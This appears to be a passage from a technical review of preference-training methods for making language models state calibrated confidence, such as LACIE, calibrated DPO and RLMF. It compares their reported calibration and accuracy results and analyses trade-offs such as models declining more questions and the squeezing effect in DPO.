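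The table gives AUROC, ECE and precision, in that order, on 1,000 new trivia questions. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The middle column shows DPO without a listener, using pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one.

| Model | Before training | DPO on correctness alone | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.54, 0.15, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.16, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.12, 0.69 |
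| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.63, 0.23, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.21, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.09, 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.57, 0.19, 0.55 | 0.63, 0.24, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.12, 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.59, 0.23, 0.64 | 0.71, 0.11, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.12, 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.53, 0.27, 0.58 | 0.65, 0.21, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.14, 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.61, 0.21, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.15, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.79 |

LACIE improved all three measures for every model. Its advantage over training on correctness alone is less consistent. The two methods were nearly tied for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and had the same ECE for the chat version of Llama 3 70B. All the training responses came from the Mistral base model, so the Llama models learned when to sound unsure from another model's mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs built from another model's responses made expressions of uncertainty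 less accurate.

These figures describe the listener's probability of accepting, not a stated confidence or the speaker's token probability. The ECE also differs from the usual one because it weights every bin equally, however few answers the bin contains. The same listener, Mistral 7B, judged the responses in training and testing, so a speaker could have learned phrases that happen to influence that model.

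Most of the models also declined to answer more often after LACIE. The researchers leave declined questions out of ECE but mention no such exclusion for AUROC. If these questions count as incorrect answers with low confidence, saying "I don't know" more often can raise AUROC by itself. That can't explain the result for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, which declined about 5% of questions after either kind of training but had an AUROC of 0.70 with LACIE and 0.58 with training on correctness alone.

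#### Results with people

To test whether the effect carries over to people, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues recruited five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The annotators saw answers to 100 trivia questions from the Mistral base model, before and after LACIE training. They thought the answers came from a teammate in a trivia game, and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers dropped items whose answer the annotator already knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

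| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 49% | 64% |

The annotators accepted 47% fewer incorrect answers, a statistically significant drop which shows that the model's improvement was not limited to the simulated listener. They accepted almost as many correct answers as before, so the model had not become less convincing in general.

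The study is small, however, and covers one base model. Each annotator judged many items, so the decisions are not fully independent. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the original model's answers were correct and the simulated listener's scores covered the whole range, so the acceptance rates may differ from those in ordinary use. Some of the trained model's responses may have contained no answer, which would make them easy to reject.

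The annotators saw no responses from the model trained on correctness alone, so the study can't separate the benefit of the listener from that of learning which answers are correct. It also tested discrimination rather than calibration, because people accepted or rejected answers without estimating how likely each was to be correct.

After training, the model hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right. Its tone could be rude. One correct answer about the month of the Pearl Harbor attack included "Confidence: 100%" and ended in "Duh". A less obvious risk is that the answer key covers only the final answer, so an invented memory can help a response win a pair if the answer is correct and the listener finds it convincing.

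### Ratings in place of correctness

Ordinary preference data contains few confidence statements, yet training on it can raise the confidence a model states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two SFT models before and after preference training, which was reinforcement learning for Llama 3 8B and DPO for Tulu 2 7B. After this training, both models mostly stated scores near the top of a confidence scale from 0 to 10, whereas the SFT versions had used a wider range.

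They traced this to the reward models used in such training. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even for responses that had been rejected in the original comparison. DPO models did the same when the researchers used βΔ(y) from the DPO loss as the reward.

Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean a higher ECE, because preference training can raise accuracy too. Leng and colleagues also tested DPO versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. The DPO version had a lower ECE than the SFT version in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

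#### The calibrated DPO loss

Calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[&\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\bigr)\\ &+\lambda\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[\Delta(y_w,\text{high})-\Delta(y_w,\text{low})]\bigr)\\ &+\lambda\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[\Delta(y_l,\text{low})-\Delta(y_l,\text{high})]\bigr)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second ranks a copy of the preferred response with a high confidence score above a copy with a low one. The third does the reverse for the rejected response. In the second and third terms, the two copies differ only in the score at the end, so the response itself cancels. The weight λ was 0.5 for Mistral and 1 for Llama.

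None of the terms contains a correctness label. A response counts as deserving high confidence if it won its comparison and low confidence if it lost. The comparisons come from 12 public datasets, with about 2,500 from each. Some contain people's preferences, and at least one contains a language model's verdicts.

CDPO trains the model to be sure of the response that wins a comparison and unsure of the one that loses, even when both are correct or both are incorrect. In one example from the earlier test with reward models, the losing response explains how to wash, vacuum, polish and wax a car, and nothing in it is obviously wrong. Leng and colleagues knew of the problem with maths questions, where both responses may reach the same result. For datasets with numerical ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings were far apart. Four of the 12 datasets had no such ratings, so they picked pairs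 from those at random.

In the "high" and "low" derivation, p becomes the chance that a response wins its comparison. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so a high score is the preferred one for exactly half of the training responses, even if 90% of them are correct. The pairs also never compare two high scores, so the model doesn't learn from them how to choose between 8 and 10.

β was only 0.01. If training reached the minimum of the loss, a response with a 55% chance of winning would get a high score with odds of about 500 million to 1. In fact, one epoch of training spread the stated scores more widely than before. The model must have stopped far from the minimum, so CDPO's results depend on when training ends as well as on the loss.

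#### Results on six datasets

Leng and colleagues started from models that had already gone through SFT and DPO. They trained one version with CDPO and another with ordinary DPO on the same preference data, to separate the effect of the confidence terms from the effect of the extra data. The table gives ECE and AUROC for Mistral 7B when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In Object Counting, the model counts the objects mentioned in a question. Professional Knowledge combines four professional subjects from MMLU, including accounting, law and medicine.

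| Test | Starting model | More DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.418, 0.525 | 0.346, 0.595 | 0.189, 0.718 |
| SciQ | 0.094, 0.584 | 0.021, 0.669 | 0.055, 0.762 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.185, 0.615 | 0.092, 0.655 | 0.068, 0.650 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.325, 0.629 | 0.217, 0.618 | 0.176, 0.685 |
| Object Counting | 0.458, 0.500 | 0.404, 0.559 | 0.322, 0.514 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.495, 0.531 | 0.368, 0.559 | 0.292, 0.614 |

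For Mistral, average ECE over the six tests fell from 0.329 to 0.241 with further DPO and to 0.184 with CDPO, so more than half of the improvement came without the confidence terms. For Llama 3 8B, further DPO left the average at 0.348, while CDPO cut it to 0.258. CDPO also raised Llama's average AUROC from 0.577 to 0.628, compared with 0.580 for further DPO.

Across both models, with and without written reasoning, CDPO had a lower ECE than additional DPO training in 22 of 24 comparisons and a higher AUROC in 21. Preference ratings therefore contain some information about correctness, enough to help on exam-style questions that look quite different from most of the training data.

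Both exceptions on ECE are Mistral's results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Without written reasoning, CDPO gave a worse ECE than further DPO (0.097 compared with 0.015) but a much better AUROC (0.724 compared with 0.522). A likely reason is underconfidence, because Mistral gets almost nine in ten of these questions right, while the training data attaches low scores to half of all responses. CDPO seems to have improved the ranking of answers by confidence but set the average confidence too low for such an easy test.

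On harder tests, the remaining errors are large. An ECE of 0.292 on Professional Knowledge is too high to treat the stated confidence as a probability, and an AUROC of 0.514 on Object Counting is close to chance.

### The model's own probabilities

*Direct Confidence Alignment* bases its preferences on the model's own token probabilities, without ratings or an answer key. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer whose token probability is 55%, the researchers copy the response, replace 95% with 55%, and label the copy as preferred over the original. They built 9,348 such pairs from MMLU and CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. They trained with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

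The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and token probability, in percentage points, and the rank correlation between the two. Both are averages over four tests.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 49 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39 | 44 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The method worked for Gemma on all four tests, including two that weren't used for training. The average gap more than doubled for Mistral. For Llama, the correlation rose slightly on MMLU but fell from 0.46 to 0.24 on CosmosQA.

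Even Gemma's success may be partly an artefact. Before training, its stated confidence and token probabilities were mostly between 90% and 100%, so most preferred responses stated a confidence in that range. The researchers acknowledge that training may simply have reinforced Gemma's tendency to state high numbers.

In the other two models, stated confidence and token probabilities diverged. Mistral's stated confidence settled in the 40% to 50% range and Llama's shifted towards 0% to 50%, while the token probabilities of both rose. The researchers had computed the targets before training, so the preference pairs did not reflect these changes.

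The form of the pairs may also have contributed. If a model habitually states 95%, that number often appears in the rejected responses, while the preferred numbers vary from question to question. Training can then lower the loss by making 95% less likely, without teaching the model which number belongs to which question. The study did not test this explanation.

#### Matching the model is not matching the facts

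Even perfect agreement with token probabilities wouldn't guarantee calibration. For any group of answers, let s be the average stated confidence, t the average token probability and a the accuracy. Then:

$$s - a = (s - t) + (t - a)$$

Training stated confidence towards token probabilities reduces only the first gap, s − t, between stated confidence and token probability. If the token probabilities are too high, the second gap, between token probability and accuracy, remains. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a token probability of 95% for every answer, the second gap is 35 percentage points.

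| | States 60% each time | States 95% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from token probability | 35 points | 0 |
| Gap from accuracy (ECE) | 0 | 0.35 |

The model that states 60% is perfectly calibrated because its two gaps cancel. Training its stated confidence to match its token probabilities would move it from the first column to the second and make its calibration much worse.

Gemma comes close to this case. On TruthfulQA, its stated confidence ended up an average of 5 points from its token probability. Both were mostly above 90%, but only about 61% of its answers were correct, which suggests it was overconfident by roughly 30 points. The exact figure is unknown because *Direct Confidence Alignment* does not report calibration against correctness.

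Taking preferences from the model's own token probabilities can still improve calibration when those probabilities are better calibrated than its stated confidence, as in several of the small open models discussed earlier. Even then, correcting the probabilities against known answers first and using the corrected values as targets is safer. This correction requires an answer key, although a small one may be enough. Without it, the stated confidence describes the model's own probabilities, which is useful for understanding the model but not for deciding whether to trust an answer.

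#### Agreement between repeated answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's own confidence from how well its repeated answers to the same question agree, rather than from token probabilities. They call a model "faithfully" calibrated if its stated confidence matches this estimate, and "factually" calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that repeats the same misconception every time and states 100% confidence is faithfully but not factually calibrated.

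RLMF starts with SFT, which teaches the model to state its confidence after each sentence. It then uses GRPO instead of DPO. The reward depends mainly on faithful confidence, with additional terms for correct answers, factual calibration and the right format.

RLMF also trains the model to judge its own success. For each response, let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the estimate from repeated answers, and let F̂ be the model's own prediction of that share. The researchers compute:

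$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the more accurately the model predicts the share of sentences in which its confidence is close. If the confidence is close in eight of ten sentences and the model predicts 80%, the multiplier is 2. If the model predicts 50%, the multiplier is still 1.91, so only very poor predictions lower the multiplier much.

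The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. In the table, faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Brier score here compares correctness with the agreement among repeated answers, not with the stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT + GRPO | 0.77 | 0.20 |
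| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT + RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT + GRPO | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT + RLMF | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The 63% is for Qwen, which standard GRPO left slightly less faithful than before training. The improvement for Llama was 9%.

For Qwen, RLMF improved both faithfulness and the Brier score. For Llama, it made the stated confidence more faithful than GRPO did, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.26 compared with 0.20. Llama's stated confidence had come to match an internal estimate that, on average, predicted correctness slightly less well than always stating 50% confidence, which would have scored 0.25.

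## Does the preference stage make the model's answers less accurate?

In most of the calibration studies, accuracy stayed about the same or rose after the preference stage, but two studies found clear losses. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Mistral 7B lost up to 12 percentage points of accuracy, although both responses in each training pair contained the same answer. The base models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with LACIE lost 10 to 12 points, mainly because they declined many more questions. How serious LACIE's loss is depends on how one counts declined questions.

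### Counting the questions a model declines

Suppose a model faces the same 1,000 questions before and after training, and sometimes says "I don't know".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 8 | 253 |
| Correct | 560 | 448 |
| Incorrect | 432 | 299 |
| Overall accuracy | 56.0% | 44.8% |
| Attempted accuracy | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 questions that the model gets right, falls by 11.2 points. But attempted accuracy, which leaves out the questions the model declined, rises by 3.5 points. If a paper reports only one of these figures, the same training can look harmful or helpful depending on which one it reports.

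After training, the model gives 112 fewer correct answers and 133 fewer incorrect ones. If a correct answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing and an incorrect answer loses k points, the total score changes by 133k − 112. The trained model therefore scores higher than before if an incorrect answer loses more than about 0.84 points, and lower if there is no penalty for guessing.

To tell whether training made the model worse at answering, one can compare it with the original model on the 747 questions it still attempts. Neither percentage shows this, because the trained model attempts fewer questions. If the original got 460 of those 747 right, 12 more than the trained model, then training made the model less accurate on them, and attempted accuracy rose only because the 253 declined questions were harder.

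The same problem arises in long responses, where accuracy is the share of claims that are correct. A biography with 20 claims, 14 of them correct, is 70% accurate. If training cuts it to 10 claims, 9 of them correct, accuracy rises to 90%, but the reader learns five fewer facts. Some researchers therefore also measure recall, the share of facts on a reference list that a response contains.

### Accuracy before and after the preference stage

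The table gives accuracy at three points in training, with a dash where a figure is missing. LACIE had no SFT stage of its own, and *Direct Confidence Alignment* apparently had none either.

| Study and model | Test | Start | Just before the preference stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | WildHallu | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Liu and Wang, Llama 3.1 8B | FactBench | – | 78.1% | 82.5% |
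| Liu and Wang, Llama 3.1 8B | LongFact | 74.5% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Liu and Wang, Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies | 45.7% | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Gemma 2 9B | Average of four | 74.4% | – | 74.8% |
| *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Mistral 7B | Average of four | 52.1% | – | 45.5% |
| *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Llama 3.2 3B | Average of four | 45.8% | – | 56.3% |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Mistral 7B base | TriviaQA, overall | 55% | – | 45% |
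| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Llama 3 70B chat | TriviaQA, overall | 74% | – | 73% |

The rows use different measures of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the average grade of the sentences in a passage, Liu and Wang's is the share of correct claims, and the others are shares of correct answers.

#### Little change in LoVeC

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model's passages barely changed in accuracy or length. Accuracy rose by one point at each stage, a small gain for which they give no intervals. The average passage had 134 words before training, 132 after SFT and 134 after DPO. One would hope for this stability, because both responses in each preference pair contain the same sentences.

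The researchers also checked whether the writing had become more repetitive. They concluded that reinforcement learning and DPO had not reduced its variety, but their figures suggest a slight loss with DPO. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.573 before training, 0.574 after SFT and 0.534 after DPO. They read 100 outputs from each method and found no systematic loops or copied prompts, so the loss seems to be stylistic.

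#### Large gains in CURE, with an uncertain cause

Liu and Wang's pipeline, CURE, shows the largest gains. During the DPO stage alone, the share of correct claims rose by 4.4 points on FactBench, 6.1 on LongFact and 15.5 on biographies. They conclude that matching confidence to correctness also helps a model write correct claims.

Better confidence estimates could raise this figure without changing the claims, because CURE can drop claims whose confidence is below a threshold. Liu and Wang set the threshold at 0.8 when they use the model. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 50 of them correct, and at first states a confidence above 0.8 for all of them. If training lowers its confidence below 0.8 for 30 of the incorrect claims and 10 of the correct ones, 40 correct and 20 incorrect claims remain. The accuracy of the claims that are kept rises from 50% to 67%.

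It is unclear whether the published accuracy covers only claims above the threshold. The Brier score on FactBench provides a partial check. If 82.5% of a set of claims are correct and all have a confidence of at least 0.8, their Brier score can't exceed 0.208. The published score is 0.214, so the calibration figures must either include some claims below the threshold or cover different claims from the accuracy figure. Liu and Wang either did not apply the threshold for this table or applied it only when computing accuracy.

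The DPO stage may also have led the model to make fewer claims. Liu and Wang don't report the number of claims at each stage. They report that the finished model's recall remains competitive with the untrained model's on FactRBench, a set of questions with reference lists of facts. However, the finished model had also gone through a further round of training, so this result doesn't show the effect of DPO alone.

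Another experiment weakens the idea that better calibration alone improves the claims. Using GRPO to train only calibration led to a lower ECE than DPO did, but accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.5%. The reasons for doubt that a larger model wrote into the DPO pairs may matter more. In CURE, the reasoning comes before the claims, so learning to reason more like the larger model could change which claims the smaller one makes.

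Before DPO, accuracy on LongFact rose from 74.5% to 85.1% after SFT, then fell to 83.7% after the round of GRPO for format. Part of the rise may reflect a different way of dividing text into claims, because a separate program extracted the untrained model's claims from ordinary text, whereas the trained models listed their own. All the results are averages over three evaluation runs, which show how much the sampled text varies but not how much results would vary between training runs.

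#### Questions about pictures

Accuracy also barely changed in Zhao and colleagues' work on questions about pictures, from 80.3% before to 80.9% after, but precision fell and recall rose. If the question is whether a picture contains a dog, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of pictures with a dog for which the model answers "yes". Lower precision with higher recall means that the model says "yes" more often, so its answers can change even when overall accuracy hardly does.

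### When the model declines more often

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report accuracy for all their models, averaged over three training runs. The table gives overall accuracy, attempted accuracy and the share of questions declined, in that order. The middle column shows results for DPO without a listener, using pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one.

| Model | Before training | DPO on correctness alone | LACIE |
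|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 55%, 59%, 0.8% | 56%, 61%, 8.9% | 45%, 60%, 25.3% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 43%, 50%, 13.8% | 46%, 49%, 5.5% | 37%, 53%, 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 49%, 56%, 13.2% | 58%, 64%, 9.6% | 39%, 61%, 35.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 62%, 64%, 2.9% | 54%, 60%, 9.4% | 57%, 63%, 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 58%, 66%, 12.9% | 68%, 78%, 12.2% | 46%, 69%, 32.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 74%, 76%, 2.3% | 71%, 75%, 5.3% | 73%, 76%, 4.6% |

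The first entry for the Mistral base model contains an error. A model that declines 0.8% of questions and gets 55% of all questions right must get about 55% of its attempts right, not the 59% listed. The figures in each of the other 17 entries are consistent within rounding. Depending on which figure is wrong, LACIE raised this model's accuracy on the questions it attempted by about one point or about five.

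For the three base models, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also checked how the original model had done on the questions the trained model declined, so the two can be compared on the same questions.

| Base model | Original model, on questions LACIE declined | Original model, on the other questions | LACIE, on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 56% | 61% |
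| Llama 3 70B | 47% | 64% | 69% |

The original models had done much worse on the questions that the trained models declined than on the rest, so the trained models mostly declined the right questions. For Mistral, declining explains most of the lost accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model declined about 253, and the original model had answered about 84 of these correctly. On the remaining 747, correct answers fell only from about 460 to about 450, a difference within the uncertainty of the estimates.

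After LACIE training, both Llama models did about five points better on the questions they still attempted. Some of this gain may come from giving usable answers more often, rather than from getting better at answering. The original models gave no usable answer to about 13% of all questions, and these count as errors.

Declining still lost correct answers, because the original 70B model had got 47% of the declined questions right. Declining them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a correct answer does good. DPO on correctness alone gave this model better coverage and accuracy than LACIE. The DPO version declined 12% of the questions and got 78% of its attempts right, while the LACIE version declined 33% and got 69% right. LACIE did, however, make it easier for a listener to tell good answers from bad ones.

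The Llama chat models declined to answer far less often and lost less accuracy. After LACIE training, accuracy fell from 62% to 57% for the 8B model and from 74% to 73% for the 70B model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that LACIE improved these models' accuracy, but their table shows an improvement only over the versions trained on correctness alone.

Every training response contained an answer. The models apparently went from sounding unsure about wrong answers to giving no answer. The researchers count any response without an extractable answer as declined, so that category may also include irrelevant text.

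Results on TruthfulQA, a different set of questions about common misconceptions, show a similar trade-off. A separate judge model decides whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. For the Mistral base model, LACIE raised the truthful share from 27% to 55% and lowered the informative share from 99% to 90%. Answering "I don't know" more often, which usually counts as uninformative, can't explain the whole gain in truthfulness. Even if every uninformative answer counted as truthful, 45% of the answers after training would still be both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% before. DPO on correctness alone reached 39% truthful and 97% informative.

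#### Leaving out single claims

Yang and colleagues' method, LoGU, trains a model to express uncertainty about individual claims rather than decline whole questions. Replacing false claims with statements of uncertainty raises the share of correct claims almost by design, so the important measure is how many true claims the method also removes.

Their results for Mistral 7B on LongFact imply roughly 1.4 justified and 1.9 unjustified statements of uncertainty per response after SFT, and 2.9 and 2.5 after DPO. DPO therefore added about 1.5 justified statements and 0.6 unjustified ones per response. Some unjustified statements are merely vague, so the extra loss is at most about 0.6 facts per response that the model could have stated correctly. On this test, DPO seems to have removed more errors than correct facts.

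### When identical answers don't protect accuracy

*Direct Confidence Alignment* gives the strongest evidence that confidence training can change answers that it never compares. Two of the three models changed substantially:

- Mistral 7B became less accurate on all four tests. It lost 0.8 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 6.5 on CosmosQA, 7.1 on MMLU and 11.9 on TruthfulQA.
- Llama 3.2 3B became more accurate on all four, with gains from 7.1 points on CosmosQA to 16.9 on OpenBookQA.
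- Gemma 2 9B changed by at most 1.2 points on any test.

The choice of test questions can't explain the larger changes. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so Mistral's drop in accuracy from 32.8% to 21.0% is more than five standard errors. A second training run might still have given a different result.

The researchers suggest that incorrect answers in the training pairs may have lowered accuracy. A direct effect is unlikely, because an answer that comes before the confidence cancels out of the loss whether it is right or wrong. A more likely cause is that the answer and the confidence depend on the same weights.

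The results for the three models fit this explanation. During training, stated confidence and accuracy both changed a lot in Mistral and Llama but hardly at all in Gemma. With only three models, this could be a coincidence.

Llama's gains can't come from new knowledge, because the preference pairs never indicate which answer is correct. Training probably changed how the model handles the prompt. Before training, it got only 39.9% of MMLU's four-option questions right, a score low enough that a formatting problem or a habit of choosing certain letters could have been reducing it. The largest gain was on OpenBookQA, which supplied no training questions.

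Other studies show that such side effects can be small. Nikazad and Ramanujan's training on verdicts left accuracy at about 83%, and Zhang and colleagues' passages stayed about as accurate as before. Jang and colleagues saw a modest gain in accuracy on maths problems after SFT on confidence tokens alone. These studies used different models, losses and amounts of training, so they don't show which choice kept accuracy from falling.

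### When the pairs compare different answers

If the two responses in a preference pair give different answers, DPO trains the model to favour one answer over the other. Preferring correct answers often raises accuracy, as it did on all five of Parikh and colleagues' tests. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiments, it raised overall accuracy by one point for the Mistral base model, nine for Llama 3 8B and ten for Llama 3 70B.

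The chat versions of Llama lost accuracy when trained on the same pairs, by eight points at 8B and three at 70B. This is probably because the Mistral base model, which was less accurate than either chat model, wrote all the training responses. Even a weaker model's correct answers can contain poor explanations or habits that a stronger model should not learn.

LACIE's pairs also provide a weaker signal about which answer is right. In two-fifths of them, a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one, but in one-fifth the preference is reversed because the incorrect answer sounds suitably unsure. This may partly explain why LACIE did worse than correctness training for the 70B base model, though Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test LACIE without the reversed pairs.

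#### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also harm a correct answer that appears nowhere in the pair. A language model computes a score z for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities p. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of a rejected token l by adjusting the scores directly, with a step of size η. The scores then change as follows:

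$$z_l \to z_l - \eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad z_k \to z_k + \eta\,p_k \quad \text{for every other token } k$$

The scores of all the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. The table shows one step with η = 2 for the question "What is 952 − 55?", treating each answer as a single token.

| Answer | Before | After |
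|---|---|---|
| 887 (incorrect) | 70% | 88.7% |
| 897 (correct) | 20% | 9.3% |
| 907 (incorrect) | 5% | 1.7% |
| 797 (incorrect, rejected) | 5% | 0.2% |

The only purpose of the training step was to make the answer 797 less likely, but it also moved more than half of the correct answer's probability to the model's most likely answer, which was wrong. If the most likely answer had been correct, the same step would have raised the correct answer's probability. The effect therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

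DPO also pushes up the preferred response, which changes the result. At the first token where the two responses differ, the loss depends only on the gap between the two tokens' scores. The training step raises the preferred token's score, lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged, so in this simplified case the preferred token always becomes more likely. After that token, the responses continue from different text, and no matching increase offsets the downward push on the rest of the rejected response. Squeezing can then occur, and its effects can spread to other questions through the shared weights.

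When the two responses in a preference pair differ only in a final "90%" or "30%", almost no text follows the difference, so squeezing can have little effect. It can have more effect on passages with a score after every sentence, because everything after the first score has different preceding text in the two responses.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes the broader pattern, likelihood displacement, in which even preferred responses lose probability. The evidence for it comes from general preference training. The calibration studies report accuracy, which doesn't always reveal it. In the table above, a model that always gives its most probable answer outputs "887" both before and after the step, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though the correct answer has become much less likely. Squeezing and displacement are therefore plausible but inferred causes of lower accuracy in calibration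 training, whereas there is some direct evidence for the effects of declining more often, of pairs that favour correct answers and of shared weights.

#### Calibrated DPO and general ability

Calibrated DPO combines ordinary pairs, which compare different responses, with pairs that show the same response with different confidence scores. Leng and colleagues state that, compared with standard DPO, it lowers ECE without reducing accuracy.

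They also tested general ability after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same two confidence terms. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn conversations, and slightly lower on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical requests. Llama scored 8.05 compared with 8.00 on MT-Bench, and 14.1 compared with 14.6 on Arena-Hard. Mistral scored 7.95 compared with 7.84 on MT-Bench, and 9.9 compared with 10.5 on Arena-Hard.

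Asking for a confidence too often during training may itself make answers worse. When Leng and colleagues added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the uncorrected reward model, Llama's scores fell to 7.81 on MT-Bench and 13.4 on Arena-Hard. They blame the repeated request, and MT-Bench scores did tend to fall as more prompts included it. But the version with the corrected reward model was trained on the same prompts and scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's MT-Bench score was almost unchanged at 7.83, and its Arena-Hard score rose to 11.7.

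### Ways to protect the answers

If both responses in a preference pair give the same answer, and the answer comes before the confidence, DPO has no direct effect on the answer. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' passages stayed stable, which supports this design. But it is not enough, because training can still change answers through the shared weights, and Mistral lost accuracy in *Direct Confidence Alignment*.

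Masking a token excludes it from the loss. When both responses in a DPO pair give the same answer before stating their confidence, masking the answer changes nothing because its terms already cancel in the loss. Masking would matter for text after the first difference between the responses, such as the later sentences in Zhang and colleagues' passages, but their experiments don't include such a mask.

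Liu and Wang use a mask to protect the model's stated confidence while their last stage trains its claims. On FactBench, this stage raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.4% without lowering AUROC. They did not run this stage without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

The remedy for a preferred response that loses probability is an added likelihood term, which rewards the model for keeping that response likely. For calibration, it should cover only the confidence:

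$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(c_w \mid x, a)$$

Here c_w is the preferred confidence, a is the answer before it, and α sets the weight of the added term. If the term covered the whole response, the model would learn wrong answers along with the low confidence that suits them, as it does in SFT on wrong answers. Fodeh and colleagues use a term of this kind when training models to extract records from text, so expecting it to help with stated confidence is an extrapolation.

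#### Separating the answer from the confidence

The only way to guarantee that training doesn't make the answers less accurate is to have the original model write them and use the trained model only to score them. Zhang and colleagues' iterative tagging does this. The accuracy of the passage can't change because training doesn't alter the model that wrote it.

Calibration doesn't seem to get worse either. The DPO version of Llama 3 8B had about the same Brier score on these fixed passages as on its own passages, but the comparison is only approximate because the two sets differ.

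This doesn't require storing two full models. Zhang and colleagues trained their model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones, here less than 1% of the total. One could switch the additional weights off while the model writes and on while it scores. Scoring takes extra time, but their method ran 10 to 20 times faster than methods that estimate confidence from repeated samples, even including the time needed to write the passages.

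This separation also prevents the answers from improving. Llama 3.2 3B would not have made the gains reported in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, and CURE's higher accuracy depends on training the model that writes the claims. Separation suits a model that already answers well and only needs its stated confidence corrected.

#### Keeping answers that the model would decline

If accuracy falls mainly because the model declines questions, it can give its best answer with low confidence instead of saying "I don't know". The user can then decide which answers to ignore. For the questions that LACIE's Mistral model declined, a third of the original answers were correct. This approach would have kept those correct answers while still warning the user about the rest.

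Raising Liu and Wang's confidence threshold removes more doubtful claims, and lowering it restores them, without any further training. Their training also subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, correct or not, and this is harder to undo. With a penalty of 1, a correct claim earns nothing and an incorrect one loses a point, so the model has no reason to add claims. They found that this setting made the model too cautious and reduced recall, and they chose a penalty of 0.6.

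*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on confidence improved AI agents' calibration without reducing their task success.

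## How does it compare with supervised training alone and with reinforcement learning?

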